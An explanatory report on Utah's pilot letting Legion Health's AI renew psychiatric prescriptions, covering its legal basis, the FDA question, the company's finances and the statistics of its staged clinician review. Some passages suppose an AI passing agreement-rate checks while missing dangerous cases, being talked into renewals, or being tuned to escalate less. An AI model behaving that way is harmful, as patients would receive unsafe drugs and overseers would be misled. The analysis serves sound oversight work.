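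OAIP also says it forbids companies to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in the terms that users accept. This rule is useful because patients rarely read those terms. But neither the ban nor the insurance requirement is among the obligations in OAIP's October 2025 contract with Doctronic. The state may have added them later, since its presentation lists "terms and conditions updates to clarify liability" among the improvements to that pilot. Anyone relying on these protections would first need to check whether the contract Legion signed in March included them.

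### How an agreement continues or ends

The 2024 act allowed one 12-month extension of an agreement, and H.B. 320 raised the limit to two. If Legion's term began in March 2026, it could run until March 2029. However, a contract signed under the old law may mention only one extension and need amending.

Legion must request an extension at least 30 days before its current term ends. If the term ends in mid-March 2027, Legion has to apply by about mid-February. If it launches on 31 December, it would have roughly six weeks of experience by then to support its request.

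OAIP can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no legal right to remain in the program. Once the agreement ends, the company loses its protection, so DOPL could treat further AI renewals as unlicensed practice. For a lesser failure, Doctronic's contract lets OAIP demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the contract becomes void and DOPL regains its normal powers.

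This is probably the state's strongest power over a company, because the state can use it without proving negligence in court. But OAIP has to learn of a problem first. It must audit companies and collect their monthly reports, and Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of. However, a patient who becomes ill after a bad renewal may go to an emergency room and never tell the company.

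The rules are stricter for pilots in which AI may start a treatment, such as Nolla's. Those companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and a physician must then check every case again. OAIP doesn't describe a similar automatic stop for renewals. It could order one, but the AI would keep sending prescriptions until it did.

### Whether federal law allows it

The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows pharmacies to dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them. States decide whom to license, and Utah has not licensed Legion's AI. OAIP says its agreements do "not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession."

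Whether a renewal is lawful therefore seems to depend on the physician named on it. OAIP's position that this physician issues the order is convincing while a physician reads every request. Once the physician is involved only through a protocol, an opponent could argue that the AI is the real prescriber. Utah could answer that medicine has long used standing orders, under which a nurse, for example, gives vaccines to patients the physician has not met. The comparison is reasonable, but the nurse, unlike the AI, is licensed and can be disciplined for a careless decision.

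The software may also be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a company to obtain authorization before selling one. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, broadly where a professional can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. An AI that questions patients and sends prescriptions to a pharmacy without prior review does not fit that description well.

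*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) concludes from the FDA's guidance that Doctronic's use of AI meets the definition of a device. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes a New England Journal of Medicine article that says the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". The article adds that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts. By the same reasoning, Legion's AI would appear to be a device too.

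Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. This position helps them against the FDA, but it implies that the AI is practicing without a license, a requirement Utah has merely agreed not to enforce. If the AI is only a tool that a physician uses, it looks more like a device, which the FDA regulates. Bressman would resolve this by licensing clinical AI under common national standards, with tests before use and monitoring afterwards. No such license exists, and the tests would be difficult to write. Bressman argues that passing a medical exam no longer proves much about an AI.

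The FDA has not ruled on either pilot. It declined to comment on Doctronic's, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In July 2026, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, so Legion's had no FDA authorization then. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for FDA authorization.

On 18 August, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes rating a product's risk partly by how independently it acts, from giving general information to acting fully autonomously (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Legion's AI would presumably move up that scale as clinicians checked less of its work. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper also raises the idea of judging such products by their competence,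 which is closer to how states assess doctors.

But the paper does not change policy or address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out these ideas. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt it does when a device can perform a doctor's duties. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. The FDA is therefore very unlikely to issue a firm rule before Legion's planned launch.

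Congress could settle part of the question. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a House bill from January 2025, would count AI as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorized it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the technology. OurCongress lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In June, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) applied similar conditions to prescribing in the military health system.

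Bressman takes the House bill as a sign that the law is at best unsettled. That is fair, although members of Congress sometimes propose bills to confirm what they believe the law already allows. The bill's conditions are more revealing, because Legion's AI would fail the FDA condition unless the FDA authorized it. It might also fail the other condition, because Utah authorized it through a temporary contract rather than a statute that lets AI prescribe these drugs.

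OAIP replies that its agreements apply only to Utah's professional practice laws and do not interfere with the FDA's authority over software and devices. This is correct, but it also means Utah's approval does not protect a company from the FDA. Doctronic's contract makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. If Legion's contract does the same, the FDA could require Legion to stop even while it was meeting all of Utah's conditions.

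## Legion Health's business and what it has published

All of Legion Health's known income comes from a telepsychiatry clinic in Texas, where human clinicians treat patients remotely and insurers pay most of the bill. The company would therefore still have a business if the FDA stopped the Utah pilot. Patients using the Utah service will pay a monthly fee themselves, and many may deal only with software.

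### The clinic and its money

Yash Patel, Arthur MacWaters and Daniel Wilson, former roommates at Princeton, founded Legion in 2021. Patel, the chief executive, had worked on Medicare and Medicaid payment policy at the Congressional Budget Office. Wilson, who runs the technology, came from Microsoft, and MacWaters, the president, came from the consulting firm McKinsey. Their published biographies mention no clinical training.

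Legion Health's job advertisement *Psychiatric Mental Health Nurse Practitioner (PMHNP)* lists five psychiatrists on the company's advisory board, including Madhukar Trivedi, a professor at UT Southwestern. Kim reports in *Utah let an AI prescribe Prozac without a doctor*, an article on a job board, that Legion was advertising for a chief medical officer after Utah's approval. The duties included making sure that the company's AI workflows were clinically sound. Legion may have been replacing someone, so the vacancy doesn't prove that it designed the renewal system without a senior doctor in charge. But its launch posts and advertisements don't name the physician who wrote the AI's protocol.

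The founders built the clinic around insurance because few psychiatrists accept it. In an earlier launch post on the Y Combinator site, they write that only about half of US psychiatrists take commercial insurance, compared with over 90% of other specialists. They blame the cost of staff, offices and disputed claims, and propose to cut these costs with telehealth and AI. Legion hires its own clinicians, mostly nurse practitioners supervised by psychiatrists. According to the Legion Health advertisement, a first appointment lasts an hour and a follow-up 30 minutes. The clinic also treats bipolar disorder and prescribes controlled substances, so its staff handle many cases that the Utah AI must refuse.

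The clinic has grown quickly. In March 2026 the company's software supported about 2,200 patients, and by December Legion said it had treated nearly 10,000. The first figure probably covers current patients and the second everyone it has seen. The nursing advertisement lists more than 20,000 visits in two years and $4.2 million in annual recurring revenue, which is current regular income projected over a year. Kim cites later company figures of 25,000 visits and $5 million. These numbers suggest a real clinic with paying patients. However, a clinic that built most of its practice in about two years cannot have followed many people through long maintenance treatment, which is the kind the Utah patients will receive.

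The December funding was a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round from venture capital firms. Nava Ventures led it, and Y Combinator and Alumni Ventures also invested. Existing backers took part too, including founders of the health companies Function Health and Modern Health, according to Pennic. The $17 million brought Legion's total funding to more than $23 million. Legion will use the money to expand to more states, according to Constantin.

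Hart gives the price of the Utah service as $19 a month, which Yahoo Finance rounds to $20. A patient would therefore pay $228 a year, or $57 for each 90-day renewal. Legion doesn't say in its launch post whether the fee covers the clinician visit patients need every six months.

The pilot will not earn much at that price. Even if Legion attracted the 500 to 1,250 patients it would need to finish the staged review by March, they would bring in only about $9,500 to $24,000 a month. Going by the nursing advertisement's figure, the clinic was already making around $350,000 a month. The pilot is worth far more to Legion as a demonstration. The same advertisement cites Utah's approval as a reason to expect tenfold growth within a year, and says that AI will reduce the cost of clinical labor, moving the industry's economics "from humans to tokens." Tokens are small pieces of text, and AI companies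 usually charge by the number their models process.

### What is known about the technology

Legion's software, Northstar, combines patients' records, insurance checks, scheduling and pharmacy coordination. AI agents do much of the routine work. These are language models that can take actions, such as booking an appointment, as well as write text.

The company says this automates 95% of its administrative work, but doesn't explain whether that means tasks, staff hours or something else. The best supporting detail is in *Founding Engineer*, another Legion Health job advertisement, which says that one human support lead serves more than 2,000 patients. That would be impressive, but it has little bearing on the pilot, because a scheduling agent's mistake causes a missed appointment that someone will notice and correct, while an AI that overlooks early mania may cause serious harm before anyone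 knows.

Legion has published no technical description of the renewal system. Some parts could run on fixed rules, since ordinary code can check whether a drug is on the formulary, whether two names match and whether six months have passed since the last visit, and will give the same answer every time. Other parts probably need a language model, and the required notice about generative AI implies that one handles at least some of the conversation.

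Legion Health's engineering advertisement describes language-model agents with "safety rails", and workflows built as state machines, which are programs that allow only certain steps in a certain order. A state machine could, for example, stop a prescription from reaching a pharmacy before the identity check is complete. The advertisement also mentions audit trails, which would let a reviewer reconstruct what happened in a disputed case. The renewal system may combine agents and state machines too, but the advertisement describes the company's software as a whole, and Legion may have built this system differently.

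It is especially unclear whether the model or the rules make the final decision. The model might only turn the patient's answers into entries on a form, with fixed rules deciding whether to renew. Or it might assess the case itself, with rules that only block certain outcomes. For the fictional man in Salt Lake City, a rule could escalate anyone who reports sleeping three hours a night, but no simple rule would catch two new businesses and friends who say he talks too fast. The system would need a model that recognized the pattern. A model with that freedom could also make less predictable mistakes, and a patient might be able to persuade it to renew.

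Legion has not publicly named the model it uses for renewals. The engineering advertisement lists OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, among the company's suppliers, but it doesn't name a model or link either supplier to renewals. The public therefore can't look up how the model performs on existing medical tests or know whether patients' answers will pass through an outside company. OAIP says health privacy law applies in full to the pilots.

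AI companies often replace their models, and a new version can answer the same questions differently. Neither the state's summary nor TechRepublic's account of the agreement mentions a requirement that Legion repeat the staged review after changing models. Without one, Legion could pass the review with one model and then renew prescriptions with another.

The founders say on the Y Combinator page that the safety review draws on "medication and chart context." For patients of Legion's own clinic, that could include years of notes. But the pilot also accepts prescriptions from other prescribers, and the company doesn't say how it would get those patients' charts. For someone like the Ogden teacher, whose family doctor prescribes her sertraline, the chart might contain little more than her photographs and answers.

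### Claims about safety and quality

Legion's launch posts, advertisements and statements to journalists contain no study of the renewal system. They give no error rate, no description of a test set (a collection of cases with known correct answers) and no clinical outcomes. They do contain several confident claims:

| Claim | Support that Legion gives |
|---|---|
| The AI can renew selected drugs safely | A list of safeguards, but no test results |
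| The clinic provides "measurably better care" | No measurements |
| Most patients improve, and see a provider within a week | No figures |
| Patient satisfaction and retention lead the industry | No scores and no comparison |

The safeguards are worth having, but a list of them describes only how the system is meant to work. A patient can't learn from it how often the AI misses suicidal thoughts or renews a drug that a psychiatrist would have stopped.

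Satisfaction and retention are also weak evidence of good care. Patients may be pleased with a service that quickly gives them what they ask for, even when someone should have questioned the request. High retention could mean that care is good, or that people stay on a drug longer than they need to.

Legion could have produced better evidence without putting anyone at risk. It could take past renewal requests from the Texas clinic, remove the patients' names, run the AI on them and compare its decisions with the clinicians'. It could add invented cases of mania, pregnancy and suicidal thinking, which would be too rare among real requests to test properly. It could also publish the clinic's patients' scores on a standard depression questionnaire before and after treatment. This evidence would not settle how the AI performs with real patients in Utah, who might answer carelessly or lie, but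 it would give outsiders a starting point.

The company may well have done some of this privately. Utah's clinical reviewers look at the evidence behind a proposal, so Legion would have had an obvious reason to test its system before showing it to them. But patients and their doctors cannot judge evidence they haven't seen. Brent Kious, the University of Utah psychiatrist, told Hart there should be more transparency and "more rigorous testing before people are asked to use this."

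The pilot should eventually produce some figures. Legion's monthly reports to the state must include complaints and adverse outcomes as well as its agreement rate, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) says it verifies the key numbers. It is less clear when the public will see them. OAIP points out that its agreements are public, so anyone can see what a company has to report, but this does not commit the office to publishing each report. Some figures may appear in OAIP's annual report to the Legislature, and anyone can file a public records request for material it hasn't released.

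### A global first and a national service

In April, Hart reported that Patel had described the pilot as a global first. On 6 January, however, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) had already called Doctronic's program the first in the country with state approval to let AI take part in renewal decisions. Legion's pilot is Utah's first devoted to psychiatric drugs, which is a much narrower distinction.

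Getting permission first also matters less than treating patients first. If any AI has already renewed a sertraline prescription in Utah, it was almost certainly Doctronic's.

Legion promised on its refill site that service would be "nationwide 2026", and MacWaters said publicly that it would be in every state "very very quickly", though he declined to give Hart a timeline. By early December, the AI service had not started in any state, so it will not be available nationwide by the end of the year.

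Utah's agreement with Legion applies only in Utah. Each state has its own rules on who may prescribe, and most have no office that can waive them. Dinsmore, a law firm, notes that several states have discussed programs like Utah's, while others have moved to limit AI in health care. Legion could open its human-staffed clinic in a new state by hiring clinicians licensed there, and this may be most of the expansion it announced in December. Kim reports that Legion was recruiting nurse practitioners in Utah as well as Texas.

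The delay is a reason to give little weight to the founders' other predictions until they have data behind them. It does not show that the renewal system is unsafe, since start-ups often miss their launch dates and a delay may even mean that a company is being careful.

### How a flat fee affects the AI's decisions

A flat subscription is better for patients than a fee for each approved renewal, which Legion would lose whenever the AI didn't approve a request. Legion earns the same $19 a month whether the AI approves a request or passes it to a clinician.

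An approval that no clinician reads costs Legion almost nothing, but an escalation takes a clinician's paid time. Legion offers nurse practitioners in Texas $120,000 to $230,000 a year, or roughly $60 to $115 an hour for full-time work. If Utah clinicians cost about as much, a 15-minute escalation would cost $15 to $29, about as much as the patient pays in a month or more. A 30-minute appointment would cost twice that.

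Legion wouldn't necessarily have to discourage escalation to survive. If one request in ten took 15 minutes of a clinician's time, the average cost would be under $3 per request, which a $19 fee could cover. Legion would have more reason to discourage escalation if the rate rose to one in three, or if many cases needed a full appointment. But it might be able to bill patients' insurers for those appointments, as it does in Texas, and escalation could then make money. The company hasn't said whether it will bill insurers in Utah.

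Subscribers can also cancel. They may decide the service isn't worth paying for if their requests keep going to a clinician, and they no longer need it if they stop taking the drug. Legion therefore has a financial reason to make renewals easy and keep patients renewing. Ordinary clinics also earn more from patients who stay, but a psychiatrist with a long waiting list can easily replace a patient who leaves.

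Legion also has incentives to be careful. It needs the pilot to succeed if it wants approval from other states, and one well-publicized death could end that plan. Saving $20 of a clinician's time is trivial compared with that risk. While clinicians are checking every case, careless approvals would also lower the agreement rate Legion needs in order to advance. The temptation to escalate less would be greatest later, when reviewers see only a small sample and the company has many more subscribers.

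OAIP sensibly tells companies to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly. It also assures them that they gain nothing by escalating less, but that would be true only if the contract included a payment or penalty to offset the cost of escalating, and OAIP doesn't describe one.

The state could check for the problem by tracking the share of requests that the AI escalates. A sharp fall after the first 1,250 cases would need an explanation, since it might mean that the AI had improved or that Legion had loosened its criteria. But neither the Utah Department of Commerce nor TechRepublic lists the escalation rate among the monthly figures. They mention accepted and denied renewals, and a request that a clinician eventually approves could count as accepted.

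## What the staged clinician review can and cannot show

Legion has published no tests of its renewal system, so the review of its first 1,250 requests may be the first public evidence of how well the AI decides. The review should show fairly well whether the AI usually reaches the same decision as a clinician, but it will show much less about how often the AI renews a drug for someone who should not have it, because such requests are probably rare and the reviewer may miss them too.

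### The three stages

| Stage | Requests | When a clinician checks | Agreement rate needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | More than 99% |
| 3 | All later requests | Monthly random sample, reportedly 5% to 10% | None stated |

In the third stage, incidents also trigger audits, according to TechRepublic.

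Official descriptions differ on who does the review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy specifies a licensed physician in its summary of the agreement but a licensed clinician on its page for the pilot. TechRepublic's account of the agreement also refers to a licensed clinician. The difference matters because most of Legion's clinicians are nurse practitioners. An experienced psychiatric nurse practitioner could be a better judge of these cases than a physician from another specialty, but patients should be able to find out which one is reviewing their case.

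The reviewers will probably work for Legion. Doctronic's own physicians review its cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and OAIP does not describe a requirement for outside reviewers in the renewal pilots. In pilots where the AI may start a treatment, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, according to OAIP's answers to common questions. In that stage, two independent physicians therefore check an acne cream prescription from Nolla's AI before it goes to the pharmacy, but apparently only one clinician checks an antidepressant renewal from Legion's.

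It is also unclear whether reviewers see the AI's answer before deciding for themselves. OAIP writes that a physician reviews "each refill the AI recommends", which suggests that they do. Neither OAIP nor TechRepublic mentions hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has decided.

The same phrase doesn't specify which cases count. If reviewers check only the renewals that the AI recommends, the agreement rate won't cover requests it refused or escalated. The summary from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) refers to the first 250 "requests", which should include them. In Doctronic's contract, OAIP requires separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials, which is the better arrangement. Legion's contract may require this too, but the summary mentions only "concordance rates".

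### What Legion has to report

Each month, Legion must report to OAIP how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often clinicians agreed with it, and any complaints or adverse health outcomes. Doctronic's contract requires more, including trends its physicians have noticed and redacted excerpts from a random selection of successful and unsuccessful cases. The excerpts could be especially useful, because an official who reads a conversation may notice a question the AI should have asked.

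The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects more reporting from companies in its program. *Regulatory Relief Process*, its undated guide for applicants, adds monthly meetings, quarterly reports and an annual report by the end of the eleventh month. A public report or announcement should accompany each quarterly report and give the pilot's current stage, the results that allowed it to advance, and a general description of cases where a reviewer disagreed with the AI.

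This would answer many of the questions Legion has left open. However, the guide may be newer than Legion's agreement, and OAIP says only that it "expects" the public reports, so Legion may not be bound to produce them. Based on the likely dates of Legion's term, the annual report would also be due by mid-February 2027, only about six weeks after the planned launch.

### How much 1,250 cases can establish

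To pass the first stage, the AI must agree with the reviewer in more than 98% of 250 cases, so it can have at most four disagreements. In the second stage, it can have at most nine in 1,000 cases.

An AI that barely passed the first stage, with four clinician disagreements in 250 requests, would have a disagreement rate of 1.6%, but its long-run rate could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of long-run rates that fit such a result reasonably well, runs from about 0.4% to 4%, or from one disagreement in 250 requests to one in 25.

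An AI could also pass the first stage by luck. If its long-run disagreement rate were 3%, which is worse than Utah allows, it would have about a one in eight chance of passing. At exactly 2%, the chance would be about 44%. The second stage is much harder to pass by luck. An AI with a 2% disagreement rate would average 20 disagreements in 1,000 cases and would have less than a 1% chance of having the nine or fewer needed to pass. However, reviewers would count those disagreements only after the prescriptions had gone to pharmacies.

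These figures are for all 15 drugs together. If patients requested each drug equally often, the first stage would include only about 17 requests per drug. But common drugs such as sertraline will probably account for most requests, so the stage could end with hardly any for desvenlafaxine. Utah has since changed Doctronic's terms to require a separate 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, but OAIP mentions no such change for Legion.

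Serious harm is harder to measure than disagreement because it should be much rarer. If the true rate of serious injury were 0.24%, or about one in 420, the chance of seeing none in all 1,250 cases would be (1 − 0.0024)<sup>1,250</sup>, or about 5%. By the usual standard, a review with no serious injuries would therefore still be compatible with a rate near 0.24%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives the same figure.

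Even that is slightly generous, because in the first 250 cases a clinician can stop a bad prescription before it does any harm. Only the next 1,000 test what happens without that safeguard, and three divided by 1,000 is 0.3%. If Legion later handled 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 300 serious injuries. The true rate could well be far lower, or even zero, but the staged review cannot establish that.

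The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every injury and that each request is a separate test. The stages count requests, so one healthy patient who renews every month could supply several easy cases. Early users may also differ from later ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a review of Doctronic's pilot, lists "unknown self-selection bias in users" as one reason the office cannot yet judge the safety of AI renewals with confidence. People who join Legion's waitlist may be unusually well organized and comfortable with technology, so a good record with them might not carry over to people who are more forgetful, more isolated or more seriously ill.

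### How an unsafe AI could pass

Suppose 99 of every 100 renewal requests should be approved and one should not, perhaps because the patient is becoming manic. A program that approved every request without reading it would be right 99% of the time but would miss every dangerous case.

What this program lacks is sensitivity, which here means the share of dangerous requests that the AI stops:

sensitivity = dangerous requests stopped ÷ all dangerous requests

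The program's sensitivity is zero, but this has little effect on its agreement rate because dangerous requests are so rare. If one request in 100 were dangerous, the program would have about an 89% chance of passing Legion's first stage. The second stage would be close, because the program would pass with nine or fewer dangerous requests in 1,000 but fail with 10, assuming it made no other mistakes.

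The following example compares three imaginary systems in the second stage. Each receives 1,000 requests, nine of them dangerous. The reviewers are always right, and they count an unnecessary escalation as a disagreement.

| System | Dangerous requests stopped | Safe requests stopped | Agreement rate | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 9 | 0 | 99.1% | 0% | Passes |
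| Misses the subtle cases | 6 of 9 | 5 | 99.2% | 67% | Passes |
| Is very cautious | 9 of 9 | 20 | 98.0% | 100% | Fails |

The cautious system is the only one that protects every patient, but it fails. Its 20 unnecessary escalations would annoy patients and take up some clinicians' time, but most people would accept that to avoid nine dangerous renewals. If Utah counts disagreements this way, Legion could improve its score by making the AI less cautious. Utah may instead count only renewals that a clinician would have refused. The cautious system would then pass, but so would the one that approves everything.

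Legion's system should do much better than a program that approves everything, because it has fixed exclusions and must escalate signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts. The middle row is a more realistic worry, because a system could reliably catch a patient who reports being suicidal or pregnant but miss one who describes the early signs of mania as good news.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made the same general point about Doctronic in a letter to Utah's Medical Licensing Board. It argued that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" and that an evaluation should also test whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. Doctors have a professional interest in keeping this work, but the arithmetic supports their argument.

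A few more figures would expose the problem:

- how many requests the reviewers thought should not go through, and how many of those the AI had stopped
- how many disagreements were unsafe approvals and how many were unnecessary escalations
- how serious each unsafe approval could have been
- how many patients went to a hospital, changed treatment or stopped taking the drug in the following months

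Utah already collects some of this in other pilots. Doctronic has graded its disagreements by medical risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on that pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In pilots where AI may start a treatment, a company needs only 95% agreement to leave the first stage, but its AI must not have missed any "hard stops", which are conditions that should always prevent a prescription. That is a better test than Legion's, even though 95% sounds less strict, because it allows some unnecessary caution but doesn't allow the AI to miss a known danger.

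However, the staged review would contain too few dangerous requests to measure sensitivity well. If the AI stopped all nine in the example above, its long-run sensitivity could still be as low as about 72%. Testing the AI on invented cases could give a more precise estimate. If it stopped all of 300 varied and realistic dangerous cases, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. In its guide, OAIP asks applicants to submit their own test cases and a product demo that officials can try to break. If Legion did this before signing, OAIP may already have such evidence.

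### Why reviewers may agree too easily

The discussion so far has assumed perfect reviewers, but the AI can influence real ones. A reviewer who opens a case marked as suitable for renewal may need only a click to agree, but would have to find a reason to disagree and perhaps call the patient. After a hundred sensible recommendations, a reviewer naturally expects the next to be sensible too. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the American College of Physicians warns of it in its letter but gives no figures.

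*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the effect can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

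The effect on Legion's reviewers could be smaller. Rating a mammogram on a multi-category scale is harder than deciding whether to renew sertraline, and Legion's reviewers will know they are testing the AI. But experience didn't fully protect the radiologists from the effect, so Utah shouldn't assume that a license will protect these clinicians.

Deference also makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose an AI wrongly approves eight dangerous requests in 1,000. Independent reviewers who caught all eight would agree with the AI 99.2% of the time. If they deferred to the AI on four of the eight, agreement would rise to 99.6%, even though four patients would get a drug they should not have.

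Blinding would largely prevent this, and it should add very little work because a clinician has to read each of the first 250 cases anyway. At five minutes a case, that reading takes about 21 hours. Utah could also add some invented dangerous cases to the reviewers' queue without identifying them. The share that reviewers caught would show how closely they were reading.

Neither step would help if the reviewer and the AI lacked the same information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its memorandum that a pharmacy fill record may not show a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which could change whether an SSRI is safe. A full medical record might show it. If a patient does not mention the diagnosis, the AI may approve the renewal, and a careful clinician who reads the same answers may agree.

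The same could happen with the fictional Ogden teacher's out-of-date label. A reviewer with only the same information as the AI would also approve the old dose, and their shared mistake would be counted as an agreement.

### When clinicians disagree with each other

A high threshold has a different problem if clinicians disagree with each other. Some renewals are matters of judgment. One psychiatrist might renew an antidepressant for a patient who reports sleeping a little worse, another might want to talk to the patient first, and neither would be clearly wrong.

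If clinicians split evenly over four requests in every 100 and agreed about the rest, an AI that got every clear case right would still disagree with an independent reviewer on about two of the four disputed requests. Its agreement rate would average about 98%. It might pass Legion's first stage by luck, but it would almost certainly fail the second, and no improvement to the AI could reliably make it pass.

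Disagreement among reviewers seems to be a problem in Utah. Doctronic's physicians at first agreed with only 91% of its AI's approvals, according to Fierce Healthcare, and second physicians often overruled the first. The state told the medical board in a presentation that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. Legion's patients have a narrower range of conditions and drugs, so its reviewers may agree more often, but 99% agreement is a lot to expect.

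If Legion does report more than 99% agreement, there are at least two explanations. The requests may be so simple that almost any clinician would give the same answer, which would be good news for the company's plan. Or the reviewers may be following the AI. To tell which, Utah would need two clinicians to judge some of the same cases separately, without seeing the AI's answer. In its guide, OAIP asks companies for almost the same thing, a comparison of disagreement with the AI against "a measured baseline of human-human disagreement rates". That baseline is probably the most valuable figure Legion could add to its reports.

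### What the design does well

Despite these weaknesses, the staged review is a sensible way to introduce the system. Clinicians check the first 250 requests before any drug is dispensed, and no more than 1,000 further prescriptions should go out before Legion has to pass another test. If the AI has a common and obvious fault, such as misreading labels, reviewers should find it while they can still correct the prescription. An AI that disagreed with its reviewers on one request in ten would have practically no chance of passing the first stage.

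It also helps that Utah set the thresholds in advance, so Legion can't advance with 95% agreement. Without a fixed threshold, a company and an agency that both wanted the pilot to succeed could decide that 95% was good enough. The state can also end its agreement with Legion at any time, so it could respond to one very serious case without waiting for the AI to fail a stage.

Ordinary renewals rarely get this much scrutiny. OAIP's memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited attention to each patient, and says there is little national data on how carefully clinicians check renewals. Even an imperfect count from Legion would be more than most clinics have. It would be more useful if Utah gave the same cases to an ordinary clinic, because an AI that misses one dangerous request in five might be better or worse than the usual process.

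### After the first 1,250 requests

The review becomes much weaker in the third stage. If reviewers check 5% of cases at random, any particular dangerous renewal has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Suppose Legion handles 500 requests a month and wrongly approves one in 200. A monthly sample of 25 cases would have about a 12% chance of including at least one of those errors, and a sample of 50 about a 22% chance. The reviewer would still have to recognize the error.

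A random sample is better at detecting a general decline, such as one after a software update, than at finding rare and dangerous errors. Utah would be more likely to find those errors if it also reviewed cases chosen for their risk, such as those of patients who submitted a second request soon after an escalation or who later went to a psychiatric hospital. Audits after incidents may cover some of these cases, but only if Legion learns of the incident.

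Utah may soon adopt a stricter legal definition of review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation for the 2027 session that OAIP posted on 24 November 2026. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient. Only Legion's first stage could meet that definition. The later checks might still find mistakes, but the patient could already be taking the drug.

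## Clinical studies of long-term antidepressants, missed doses and routine renewals

The staged review would probably not catch a patient who keeps taking an antidepressant without needing it. If the patient feels well and reports no side effects, the AI approves the renewal, the clinician agrees, and Utah counts the renewal as a success. Brent Kious told Hart that automated renewals could add to an "epidemic of over-treatment" in psychiatry. John Torous, director of digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, thinks it takes active management to decide which patients benefit from staying on these drugs and which from reducing or stopping them.

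The opposite risk is that a patient who does need the drug runs out of it. Researchers have studied both risks, often in patients much like those the pilot will accept. They have also studied pharmacists and nurses who renew prescriptions under agreed rules. None of these studies tested an AI, so they help show how much depends on a renewal decision but not how well Legion's system will make it.

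### Whether stable patients still need the drug

The most relevant trial is ANTLER, which Lewis, Marston and colleagues describe in *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care*. They recruited 478 adults from 150 general practices in England. All had recovered from their last depression, felt well enough to consider stopping, and had taken citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine or mirtazapine for at least nine months. All four drugs are on Legion's formulary. About 70% of participants had been on antidepressants for three years or more.

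The researchers randomly assigned 238 patients to stay on their usual dose and 240 to come off it. Most of the second group took half their dose daily for a month, then every other day for a month, then only a placebo. Everyone got identical capsules so that neither the patients nor their doctors would know who was still taking the drug.

Within 52 weeks, 56% of the patients who stopped taking their antidepressant had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who stayed on it. That is roughly one extra relapse for every six people who stopped. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication*, a review of many such trials, reports lower relapse rates (about 40% without the drug and 20% with it) but a similar benefit from continuing.

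Suppose 100 patients like those in ANTLER ask for a renewal, and the drug never causes a relapse. About 39 of them will relapse whether or not they continue, 17 will stay well only if they continue, and 44 would stay well without the drug. This partly supports Kious and Torous, since a large minority of stable patients could apparently do without their antidepressant for at least a year. But continuing is still the better default when a prescriber knows nothing else about the patient.

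The 17 and the 44 would give the AI the same answers, because they all feel well and would all say that the drug is working. More questions about symptoms would not distinguish the two groups, and a psychiatrist could not do it reliably at a single renewal either.

ANTLER provides less evidence about the patients most likely to be taking a drug for too long, because more than 90% of its participants had been depressed at least three times, which is a good reason to stay on treatment. After a single episode of moderate to severe depression, guidelines typically recommend only six to 12 months of an antidepressant, according to *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice*. The same article reports an average treatment length of about four years in Australia. In the United States, nearly half of users have taken antidepressants for more than five years, as Moncrieff,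 Hobday and colleagues (2025) note in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*.

Someone who was depressed once, five years ago, and has taken sertraline ever since would easily meet Legion's stability rules. A clinician might see those five stable years as a reason to discuss stopping, but under the pilot's rules they count only in favor of renewal. Legion could reduce this problem by asking patients how many episodes they have had and whether they have thought about stopping, then referring some of them to a clinician. Hart's account of the screening questions mentions neither question.

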